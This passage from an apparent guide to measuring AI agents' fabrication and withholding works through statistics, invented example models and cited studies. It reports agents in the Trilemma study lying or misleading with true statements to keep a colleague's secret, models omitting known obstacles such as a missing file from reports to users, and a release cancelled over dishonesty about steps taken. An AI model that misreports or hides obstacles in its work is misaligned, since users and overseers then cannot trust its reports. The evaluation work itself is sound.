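| Model | Puzzle, automatic | Puzzle, free | Collision avoidance, automatic | Collision avoidance, free | Physics, automatic | Physics, free |
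|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

The two Qwen models perform nearly equally on every task when sharing is automatic, but the larger one needs many more contacts when communication is free. Someone who saw only the free condition might conclude that the larger model was worse at searching. On the puzzle, the increases are close to what the formula predicts. Qwen3.5-4B shared about half of its negative results and needed twice as many contacts as with automatic sharing, while Qwen3.5-9B shared just over a third and needed 2.4 times as many.

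GPT-6 Luna, which reported the most, lost little by communicating freely. On the puzzle and the physics task, its increase could easily be zero. Across models, the relative increase correlated at −0.91 with the rate at which agents reported their results, which is strong but based on only four models. The free condition also let agents choose their recipients and add comments, so the gap measures the combined effect of everything they did differently. Withholding was probably the largest part of that effect.

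The automatic condition also helps researchers avoid blaming silence for failures it didn't cause. When Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort, the team usually needed more contacts because its agents converged on the same few tests. In the collision-avoidance task, the agents tested an average of 11.3 different settings, down from 25.5. The team needed more contacts even when software shared every result, so silence can't have been the cause.

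### When the facts arrive and the team still fails

A poor team result may mean that nobody sent the crucial fact, or that somebody sent it and the recipient misused it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separated these cases by auditing the messages to see which facts reached the agent that made the final decision, and by giving the same model all the evidence directly. If the model still errs with all the evidence, that error isn't due to silence.

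In one task, an agent knows an error code and another holds a manual with a yes-or-no decision for every code. The first agent should send the code so that the second can reply with the right decision. With a budget of 64 tokens for messages, two Qwen models did this correctly in all 100 cases.

Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model from Google, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, yet the team still got 35 answers right. Guessing would explain that score. If the team guessed on those 32 yes-or-no questions, it would get about 16 right, and if it answered the other 18 correctly, its total would be about 34. Only the audit, not the score, showed that the first agent had usually failed to ask its question.

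A model with a tight token budget can also appear to be withholding information. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, only 74 of 100 final answers were right, because the full table didn't fit into 64 tokens. In a test with a more compact notation, the table fit and all 50 answers were correct. It is worth checking that a model had room to include a fact before blaming it for leaving the fact out.

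In another test, the recipient caused the errors. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it still answered 3 of 25 questions wrong. It got all 25 right when allowed more reasoning. An evaluator who looked only at results would have blamed the sender for those three errors.

Truthful messages can also leave out the information the recipient needs. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each can honestly report a 50% chance that they match, and after exchanging these reports neither knows any more than before. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave it in all 60. The rules of this experiment required the agents to report probabilities, but a model that habitually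 writes "there may be a problem" instead of describing the problem would leave the other agents in the same position. A planted fact should therefore count as passed on only if the message contains enough for the recipient to act on it.

### Secrets and false excuses

*Trilemma* tests what happens when an agent has a good reason to keep quiet and its colleagues press it to explain itself. Personal agents representing four employees assign two tasks over Slack, a workplace chat service. Private messages reveal that Alice and Carol, two data scientists, refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment. One of them has to join him on the first task, so each woman's agent tries to get her the second, although both women are better prepared for the first. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

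An agent in this position can invent a reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in and take the task with Bob. The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times each, which gave 140 agents representing Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among those, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the second task. Another 66 said only true things but presented a minor consideration as their real reason. Most of the remaining 28 declined to explain, and two sent no messages.

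Those results came with a moderate instruction to keep private matters private. The researchers also tried no such instruction and a much stronger one:

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the secret | Made false claims | Misled with true statements | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

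(The last three columns leave out agents that did not try to avoid Bob.)

Asking for confidentiality raised the share of agents making false claims from 21% to 29%, because agents that could no longer give their real reason often gave another one. The exact size of this increase is uncertain, since it amounts to about a dozen agents in a single scenario. Making the instruction stronger reduced disclosure from 29% to 1% without increasing false claims further. Adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't help, and the share of agents making false claims stayed at around 30%.

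The experiment is also a good example of recording what agents know. Twenty of the 41 agents that made false claims admitted in their reasoning that their claims were false. The other 21 did not, but the logs show that each had read the fact that contradicted its claim.

It would be wrong to score silence about the harassment as withholding. The silence did hurt the team, since only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, but the employees had shared the information in confidence. The evaluator's list of planted facts therefore needs a column for whether the holder may share each one. This is sometimes debatable. For example, Alice had also told a colleague privately that she was unprepared for the second task, which anyone assigning the work would want to know. Depending on the instruction, 12% to 25% of agents revealed this. The researchers treated it as confidential, but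 an evaluator who disagreed would have to count most of the agents as withholding it.

In one run with the strong instruction, an agent reasoned that any explanation would be false or revealing, quoted *Hamlet*, and sent nothing. Someone who saw only the messages could not tell this agent from one that had crashed.

### Obstacles missing from reports to users

Agents also leave things out when they report on their work to a user. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November with the GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that this happened in two tests, and that one obstacle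 was a missing file that the model had to edit. OpenAI reduced the problem by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

An agent that claims to have updated a missing file has fabricated a result, while one that lists only the work it finished has withheld the problem. Both reports may mislead the user equally, but a count of false claims would include only the first.

Brevity might explain some of the omissions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* quotes OpenAI's guide for developers, which describes the model as more concise by default than earlier ones. Nobody has shown that this conciseness is connected to the omissions. An evaluator could test the idea by asking for reports of a fixed, generous length, using a prompt that doesn't mention obstacles. If the model then mentions the missing file, it probably left the file out earlier because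 it was cutting too much, not because it was hiding a failure.

Obstacles make particularly good planted facts because the evaluator can create one by deleting a file or revoking a password, the log records exactly when the agent ran into it, and the user nearly always needs to know about it.

### Combining fabrication and withholding

It is safest to report both the fabrication rate and the withholding rate, with the counts behind them. If one model does better on both, no further calculation is needed. In the search study, for instance, GPT-6 Luna misreported less and withheld less than the other three models.

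Otherwise the choice depends on how harmful each kind of failure is, and the evaluator can make that explicit with a weighted score:

total cost = (cost of a fabrication × fabrications) + (cost of a withheld fact × withheld facts)

Suppose two invented models each learn 100 facts that their colleagues need. The quiet model passes on 60 correctly, withholds 38 and misstates 2. The talkative model passes on 85, withholds 5 and misstates 10. If a withheld fact costs 1 point, the totals are:

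| Cost of a fabrication | Quiet model | Talkative model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 + 2 = 40 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Talkative |
| 4 | 38 + 8 = 46 | 5 + 40 = 45 | Nearly tied |
| 10 | 38 + 20 = 58 | 5 + 100 = 105 | Quiet |

The quiet model withholds 33 more facts and fabricates 8 fewer, so the models tie when a fabrication is weighted 33/8, or about 4.1, times as heavily as a withheld fact. This break-even point is more useful to publish than a single score because readers who weight the two differently can still use it. The weighting works like a penalty for wrong answers on a list of set questions, except that here someone has to establish which facts the model had available.

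A misstated fact could count as both a fabrication and an omission, because the recipient never gets the correct information. The example counts it only as a fabrication, and any evaluator who uses such a score needs a similar rule to avoid penalizing a model twice for the same failure. The penalties can also differ between facts, since failing to mention a gas leak is worse than failing to mention a discount. Ideally, the people affected by the errors set the penalties in advance.

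When agents hold secrets, the score should include a separate penalty for improper disclosure. In *Trilemma*, adding the strong confidentiality instruction reduced disclosure by about 70 percentage points and increased false claims by about 7. On those two measures alone, the strong instruction is worthwhile unless a false claim does more than ten times as much harm as a breach of confidence.

### How much credit restraint deserves

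One argument for restraint is that a false statement can spread, as the claim about Heifer did in the AI Village. People can also notice a missing report and ask for it, but they have no reason to question a plausible falsehood. Saying less can also make a message easier to use. In Chu and Shen's largest lookup test, the recipient answered all 25 questions correctly when it got a reply to a specific query, but only 22 when it got the whole table.

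People can ask only about what they expect to hear. A colleague who doesn't know that a test has failed won't request the result, and in the search study the reticent models shared negative results less than any other kind of information. A score that counted only hallucinations would also reward models for holding back useful answers. In tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions they were uncertain about, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

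Developers already treat some omissions as a safety problem. *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had and hadn't taken.

Silence deserves credit when a model's evidence is poor or the information is confidential, but it deserves less when the model has good evidence and is free to share it, because silence then protects nobody from a falsehood. An evaluator can account for this by reporting how often each model shares well-supported facts alongside how often it asserts doubtful claims. A model that shares 90% of the well-supported facts and asserts 10% of the doubtful claims is exercising judgement, while one that shares 15% and asserts 10% is mostly just quiet.

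## How many messages the comparison needs

Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven outreach emails in the AI Village and fabricated in none of them. Seven such emails don't prove that the model never fabricates, even though the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero. A more useful calculation finds how often a model could fabricate and still have a reasonable chance of sending seven emails without a fabrication.

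### The limit after a clean record

If a model fabricates in a share *R* of its messages, independently each time, the chance that *n* messages are all clean is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. A model that fabricates in half its messages would send seven clean ones less than 1% of the time, but one that fabricates in 5% would do so 70% of the time. Seven clean messages are therefore good evidence against a very high rate but almost no evidence against a moderate one.

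The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a model that fabricates in none of its seven messages, the 95% upper bound on the fabrication rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%. Gemini's record is therefore compatible with a model that fabricates in a third of its emails. Its lead over GPT-5, which also sent seven, is uncertain too. If GPT-5 fabricated in four of them, two models with the same fabrication rate would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). If it fabricated in five, the figure is 2%.

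Medical researchers use the same formula to plan small safety studies. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) discusses a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. For 95% confidence, they would need nine patients.

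For larger samples, the limit is about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *R*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3, and ln(1 − *R*) is close to −*R* when *R* is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation, called the "rule of three", for samples above 30. With seven messages it gives 43%, which is too high.

The formula also gives the number of clean messages needed to exclude a given rate:

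| Rate to exclude | Clean messages needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums because they assume no fabrications. A model with a true fabrication rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of sending 59 messages without fabricating. If it fabricates once, excluding a rate of 5% takes 93 messages in total.

The numbers also hold only if the labeller catches every fabrication. The judge in the Vending-Bench Arena study caught four of the seven misaligned emails in its hand-labelled test. If a judge caught fabrications at that rate, ruling out a 1% fabrication rate would take about 524 messages with no flags instead of 299.

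If neither model has a recorded fabrication, their records can't show which one fabricates less often, however many messages each sent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a model that typically produced no failures in 2,000 samples, either before or after extra training. Each version's failure rate was probably below 0.15%, but only a much larger sample showed that the training had made failures rarer.

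### What kind of message the limit covers

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a much longer run without fabrication, totalling 5,760 attempts across five models. The models read parts of a fictional encyclopaedia, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long, and were asked about facts it never stated. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the fabrication rate is about 0.05%.

That limit is too low, because there were only 120 different questions, 20 at each of six lengths. Eliav asked each question three times in each of four document formats, to whichever of the five models could read a text that long. Counting each question as one trial raises the limit to about 2.5%.

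Some of the clean answers may also have been refusals, since declining to answer counted as correct. Eliav notes that a model that declined every question would have the same perfect score. On a separate set of questions, which contained a false statement for the model to correct, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% with the shortest text to 90% at 128,000 tokens. The zero is more convincing for the short texts, where most models seldom refused.

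Even a limit of 2.5% applies only to questions like these. Roig also asked models about things missing from their documents, and Qwen3 Next answered at least 7% of those questions anyway. The models and documents were different, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but a perfect score on one set of questions evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model's failures may be concentrated in situations that are rare in the test and common on the job. If so, a test with no failures, however large, puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the two sets of situations are alike. An agent promoting a product to a charity has a motive to invent an endorsement, and no such motive is present when a model is asked about a fictional star. Eliav's finding of zero fabrications is therefore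 weak evidence of how often the same models would fabricate in outreach emails.

### Messages from the same run

Messages in one run are rarely independent, because an agent reads its own earlier messages and repeats what is in them. The tens of emails from the Claude agents about Heifer International are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about the models than to dozens.

The formula for judges that share errors also works for messages. If every run has *m* messages, the number of equally informative independent messages is the total divided by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between messages in the same run. ρ is 0 if messages in the same run are no more alike than messages from different runs, and 1 if each run's messages are either all fabricated or all clean.

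The Vending-Bench Arena emails show how large the effect can be. Of 2,583 emails, 12.58% were misaligned. If they were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.1258 × 0.8742 / 2,583) = 0.0065

and the 95% interval would run from 11.3% to 13.9%, a width of 2.6 points. The interval that Li and colleagues report runs from 8.88% to 16.61%, which is 7.7 points wide, or about three times as wide. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the emails carry about a ninth of the information that independent ones would. They are worth roughly 280 independent emails.

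A small correlation can produce this. The 20 runs averaged 129 emails each, and if every run had contained exactly that many, a ρ of about 0.06 would be enough.

Li and colleagues got their interval from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 20 runs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate each time. Drawing individual emails would answer a different question, as *KinyaMed* (2026) explains using a test set of 17,942 rows built from only nine sentences. Resampling rows estimates how the score would change with more variations on the same nine sentences, while resampling sentences estimates how it would change with nine new ones. Someone about to deploy an agent wants to know about new runs, so runs are the right thing to resample. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this automatically.

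The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few runs. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum for a related method. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the bootstrap on maths problems generated from templates. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. The Arena interval is based on 20 runs, so it may be somewhat too narrow. The problem is worse for individual models, because the 79 agent-runs (one agent in one run) average only about six for each of the 13 models.

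Only 74.7% of agent-runs in the Arena contained a misaligned email, which also suggests that errors cluster. If errors were independent, about 99% of agent-runs of average length (33 emails) would have contained one. This check is rougher than the interval because some agents wrote far fewer emails than others, which would lower the 99% even without clustering.

The highest rate in the study, 38.1%, belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smallest model total was 21 emails, and 8 out of 21 is 38.1%, so it is tempting to conclude that the worst record was also the shortest. If it was, the exact 95% interval runs from 18% to 62%, and clustering would widen it further. But 16 of 42 and 40 of 105 also give 38.1%, and Li and colleagues' text does not say which model sent 21 emails. With 40 of 105, the interval would be about 29% to 48%. (The smallest model can't have had the study's lowest rate, 3.5%,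 because every model sent at least one misaligned email and one in 21 is 4.8%.)

Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence of a low fabrication rate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows each run to have its own fabrication rate. With a ρ of 0.1, this model raises the upper limit on the fabrication rate for seven clean emails from 35% to about 45%. In the extreme case where a run is either entirely clean or entirely fabricated, Gemini's seven emails count as a single trial and the limit is 95%.

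An evaluator should also state the units of both the numerator and the denominator. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but readers can't calculate it from these figures. Readers have the same problem with "four of 50 runs contained a fabrication" unless the evaluator also gives the number of fabricated messages.

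### When talkative runs have a different fabrication rate

A wider interval isn't enough if the number of messages in a run is related to the share that are false, which statisticians call informative cluster size. This could easily happen with agents. An agent that starts inventing successes may message more people about them, and one that writes a lot may begin to fabricate later in the run.

Suppose a model completes ten runs. In nine of them it sends 10 emails and fabricates in one. In the tenth it sends 110 and fabricates in 66. There are two reasonable ways to calculate its rate:

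- Pooling all the emails gives 75 fabrications out of 200, or 37.5%. This is the chance that an email picked at random from everything the model sent contains a fabrication.
- Averaging the rates of the ten runs gives (9 × 10% + 60%) / 10 = 15%. This is the chance for an email picked at random from a run picked at random.

The choice can reverse a ranking. A second model that fabricates in 20% of its emails in every run looks better than the first when the emails are pooled and worse when runs count equally. Someone responsible for all the recipients should use the pooled rate, because the one bad run misinformed 66 people. The average over runs is more useful to a customer who will start the agent once and wants to know how reliable its emails are likely to be.

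*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates every statistic within each cluster (a prompt and its paraphrases) before combining the results, so that a prompt with many responses doesn't count as many prompts.

An evaluator can also give runs equal weight by drawing one message at random from each run, calculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. The average rate approaches the same 15%, so this adds nothing for a simple rate. It is useful for analyses that assume independent messages, such as an ordinary regression, because each draw contains only one message per run. The evaluator can run the regression on every draw and average the estimates.

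Neither method can include a run in which the model sent nothing, since that run has no rate. If three of a model's ten runs were silent, its average describes only the other seven, and the table should make that clear. Calculating both the pooled rate and the average over runs is useful because the choice between them matters little unless they are far apart. If they are, a plot of each run's rate against its number of messages will show whether a few runs with many messages are responsible.

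### Planning the test

The first step is to choose the smallest difference that would change a decision. If nobody would switch models over a gap of two percentage points, the test doesn't need to detect one. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent messages needed from each model is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last two columns below adjust for clustering, assuming a ρ of 0.1:

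| Rates to tell apart | Independent messages per model | Runs of 10 messages | Runs of 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 197 | 38 | 24 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 83 | 51 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 888 | 552 |

Detecting small differences between low rates takes a very large number of messages. Testing every model on the same frozen histories can reduce that number, because a hard history is then hard for all of them and its difficulty partly cancels out in the comparison.

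The evaluator should add runs before adding messages to each run. Telling a 10% rate from a 5% rate takes 83 runs of 10 messages or 51 runs of 50 messages, so saving 32 runs triples the total from 830 messages to 2,550. With fewer than 44 runs, no number of messages would be enough. In the Arena, the emails were equivalent to about 280 independent ones. Doubling the emails in each run would have raised that to about 300, while doubling the number of runs would have raised it to about 560.

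Qiu measured the same effect on maths problems. A model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points between repeated draws when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With that much variation, a ten-point lead could be due to chance. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, because a model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve the others. For programming tasks from the same software project, the correlation was only about 0.04.

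Since ρ varies this much, the evaluator needs a pilot or earlier logs to estimate it, ideally for each model. A very small pilot is of little use. In Qiu's tests, when the pilot used six source questions, forecasts of how much concentration would increase the variation had errors from −38% to +20%. With 15 or more questions, most errors were between −12% and +16%.

If starting a run is expensive, a standard formula gives the best number of messages per run:

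√[(cost of starting a run / cost of one more message) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If starting a new run uses as much of the budget as 25 messages and ρ is 0.1, the best number of messages per run is 15. The runs must still be long enough to catch fabrication that starts late, as it did with Rodríguez and colleagues' bank agent.

Models that send fewer messages per run need more runs, but the increase is less than proportional. If the correlation between messages in the same run (ρ) is 0.1, a run of 7 messages gives as much information as about 4.4 independent messages, and a run of 50 gives as much as about 8.5. A model that sends a seventh as many messages per run therefore needs only about twice as many runs to estimate its rate with the same precision.

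The evaluator should then fix the number of runs and the message budget before looking at any results. Checking the results five times and stopping as soon as a difference appears significant raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. An evaluator who chooses when to stop can just as easily produce a clean record, because a model that fabricates in 5% of its messages will eventually send 59 clean ones in a row. The plan should also list which models will be compared. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and if all were equally honest, about four pairs would still differ significantly by chance. *evalci* adjusts for this by counting every pair, including any the evaluator would prefer to leave out of the report.

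Showing that two models fabricate at similar rates requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference isn't enough. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the rates. The models count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If each model fabricates in 10 of 100 independent messages, the interval runs from −7 to +7 points, so they fail the test. With 30 of 300 each, it runs from −4 to +4, and they pass.

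If two models both fabricate in 10% of messages, an evaluator needs about 620 independent messages from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within five points of each other. Far fewer can be enough when neither model's messages contain any fabrication. With 59 such independent messages from each, neither model is likely to fabricate more than 5% of the time, so they pass as equivalent. Gemini's seven emails contain no fabrication, but they would be too few for this test against any model.

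## A full comparison worked through with three invented models

Models A, B and C and all their figures are invented. Each model keeps the accounts for the same small firm and has 1,000 opportunities to send a colleague an update about a payment. The payment record is in the model's prompt for 500 of these, the easy ones, and missing for the other 500, the hard ones, where a truthful update would have to say that the model can't confirm the payment.

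| Model | Easy messages | Easy fabrications | Hard messages | Hard fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 9 | 450 | 90 |
| B | 300 | 6 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 450 | 9 | 300 | 12 |

### Totals and overall rates

| Model | Speaking rate | Total fabrications | Fabrications per opportunity | Fabrications per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99 | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| B | 35% | 16 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
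| C | 75% | 21 | 2.1% | 2.8% |

B looks best by total and per opportunity, and these two rankings must agree because every model had 1,000 opportunities. C looks best per message, so an evaluator who published only one of these columns could name either B or C as the most honest model.

Model B's low rate per opportunity is weak evidence of honesty. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers a model's hallucination rate without improving any of its decisions. Model A could match B's 1.6% by discarding about 84% of its messages at random, and each message it still sent would be as unreliable as before.

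### Equal numbers and equal situations

Suppose the evaluator keeps a random 350 messages from each model, because B sent only 350. On average, A's sample would contain about 38 fabrications, B's 16 and C's 10. The models rank in the same order as they do by per-message rate, because a random sample has, on average, the same mix of messages as the full log.

That mix is the problem. Of B's 350 messages, 300 are easy, while A's sample would contain about 175 of each kind. So the evaluator now keeps 50 easy and 50 hard messages from each model:

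| Model | Expected fabrications in 50 easy messages | Expected fabrications in 50 hard messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A and B now tie, since both fabricated in 2% of their easy messages and 20% of their hard ones. B had a better overall rate only because it seldom wrote when the facts were missing. B's fabrication rate per message, which was 1.6 times C's, is now 3.7 times C's.

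The worse model can even have the lower overall fabrication rate, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If B had fabricated in 15 of its 50 hard messages, its rate would have been 1.5 times A's in hard situations and no lower than A's in easy ones. Its overall rate would still have been only 6.0%, compared with A's 11.0%.

Keeping only 100 messages per model discards most of the data. Standardising the full results to an equal mix of easy and hard messages gives the same 11%, 11% and 3% and uses every label. The evaluator can also choose a mix that resembles the models' intended use. If the record were missing in only a tenth of messages, A and B would fabricate in 3.8% of messages and C in 2.2%.

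### What B's 50 hard messages can establish

The tie between A and B depends on 10 fabrications in B's 50 hard messages. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many kinds of interval on simulated evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results with 15 to 100 items. Here, the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 33%. The textbook formula gives 9% to 31%, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it on small evaluations because it assumes many independent samples.

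For A's 90 fabrications in 450 hard messages, the interval is 17% to 24%. The true difference between A and B in hard situations could therefore be anywhere from 10 points in B's favour to 13 points in A's. These data show no difference between the two models, but the evaluator can't conclude that they are equally honest. B's better overall rate doesn't establish that it is more honest than A, either. The data do show that B fabricated more often than C in hard situations, because C's interval is 2% to 7%.

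These intervals assume independent messages. If B's 50 messages came from ten runs of five, with a correlation of 0.1 within runs, its interval would widen to between 10% and 36%.

They also assume that the labels are correct, which is risky. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of honest messages would flag nine of 450 easy messages on average, the same number of fabrications recorded for A and C. The judge's errors could therefore account for all of the 2% rates. Arawjo advises never running statistical tests on a judge's raw labels, even if the judge agrees closely with people.

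### Whether the hard opportunities were equally hard

Opportunities labeled hard may differ in ways that matter. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined what agents do when a tool returns a faulty result. Partial or misleading data led agents to fabricate, while outright refusals, such as a denied permission, mostly led them to report the failure honestly. In 554 of the 609 runs with a fault, the agent repeated the failing call at most once. The study's explanation is that incomplete data looked plausible enough for agents to accept.

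Suppose half of the 500 hard opportunities came with a clear "access denied" and half with an incomplete payment record. A wrote 225 messages in each situation and fabricated in 9 after a denial (4%) and 81 after an incomplete record (36%). If all of B's 50 hard messages followed a denial, its 20% fabrication rate would be five times A's. If they all followed an incomplete record, B's rate would be well below A's 36%. The evaluator should therefore split the hard opportunities by the result the model received, even though B's 50 messages are too few to divide into many groups.

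### Forcing B to write

The evaluator now runs B again and requires a message at all 500 hard opportunities. Consider two possible results.

If B fabricates in 20% of the forced messages, the messages it withheld would have been about as reliable as those it sent, so its silence in hard situations was not selective. That silence still spared its colleagues about 90 fabrications, but B would do about as badly as A in a job that required it to write.

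A result of 45% means 225 fabrications in 500 messages. If B again fabricated in 10 messages at the 50 opportunities where it had written voluntarily, the other 215 came from the 450 where it had stayed silent, a rate of 48%. B would then have been good at staying silent when it was likely to fabricate. That restraint would deserve more credit, and removing it would be more dangerous.

The instruction to write could also explain the 45%, by causing some of the fabrications. The 50 opportunities where B had written voluntarily help to distinguish this from selection. If B's rate there stays near 20% when it is forced to write, selection is the likelier cause, but if the rate rises to 45% there too, the instruction probably changed B's behaviour.

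Real models have produced results resembling both outcomes, though with wrong answers instead of fabricated messages. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let models decline factual questions, then made them guess the answers to the ones they had declined. When told it could say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions and got 22% of those wrong. The published figures imply that about 64% of its forced guesses were wrong, so it was clearly more likely to decline questions it would get wrong. But it also declined more than half of the questions it could get right.

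GPT-4o, an older model, was closer to the 20% outcome. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to decline and then with one. It was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer. With the option, it declined 56.6% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest. If it was equally accurate on those same questions in the first round, it had been wrong on about 40% of the questions it later declined and 31% of those it later answered. GPT-4o tended to decline when its confidence was low, but this removed only somewhat more wrong answers than declining the same number of questions at random would have.

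The wording of the instruction can also affect how often a model answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. In a separate test, a model trained to decline answered 1% of questions, but over 90% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." B's speaking rate of 35% might reflect its prompt more than its caution, so the evaluator should try several wordings in both the free and the forced test.

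A and C should go through the forced test too. C stayed silent at 200 hard opportunities, and its 4% fabrication rate may be low partly because it wrote when it was less likely to fabricate. But to match A's 20% across all the hard opportunities, C would have to fabricate in 44% of those 200, which is eleven times its voluntary rate. C would probably still have a lower rate than A.

### Adding what each model withheld

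If the colleague needed an update at every easy opportunity, each silence there counts as withholding, because the models had the facts in view. A and C were each silent at 50 of the 500 easy opportunities (10%), and B was silent at 200 (40%). The count excludes silence at the hard opportunities because the models had no payment record to pass on, although a warning that the record was missing might have been useful.

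The choice between models now depends partly on how much worse a fabrication is than a withheld fact:

| Comparison | Difference in fabrications | Difference in withheld facts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | B has 83 fewer | B has 150 more | B, if a fabrication is more than 1.8 times as bad |
| B and C | B has 5 fewer | B has 150 more | C, unless a fabrication is more than 30 times as bad |
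| C and A | C has 78 fewer | None | C |

Even B's five fewer fabrications than C may be due to chance. B fabricated 16 times and C 21 times, each in 1,000 opportunities, so the 95% interval for the difference in their rates runs from about 0.7 percentage points in C's favour to 1.7 in B's.

### A one-page reporting template

Existing standards cover parts of what a report on such a comparison needs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), written for software engineering research, calls for the exact model version, the date and time of the test, the number of runs and the stopping rule. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a measure of uncertainty and, for confidence intervals, the confidence level. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives each model's accuracy when forced to answer beside its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, a good format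 for the voluntary and forced rates.

Moon adds that evaluators should state how they identified refusals. For one model, one reasonable method counted 20% of the replies as refusals, while another counted 1% of the same replies. Vague emails raise the same difficulty.

The template combines these requirements with those specific to silence:

| Entry | What to report | Example from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
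| Purpose | The job, and whether the agent may stay silent in it | Payment updates, silence allowed |
| Models and harness | Exact versions, settings, prompts and test dates | One harness for all three |
| Fabrication rule | Definition, evidence checked, and number of uncheckable messages | Claim not supported by the model's prompt |
| Silence rule | How empty, vague and "nothing to report" messages count | No message sent |
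| Size of the test | Runs, opportunities, message budget and stopping rule | 1,000 opportunities each |
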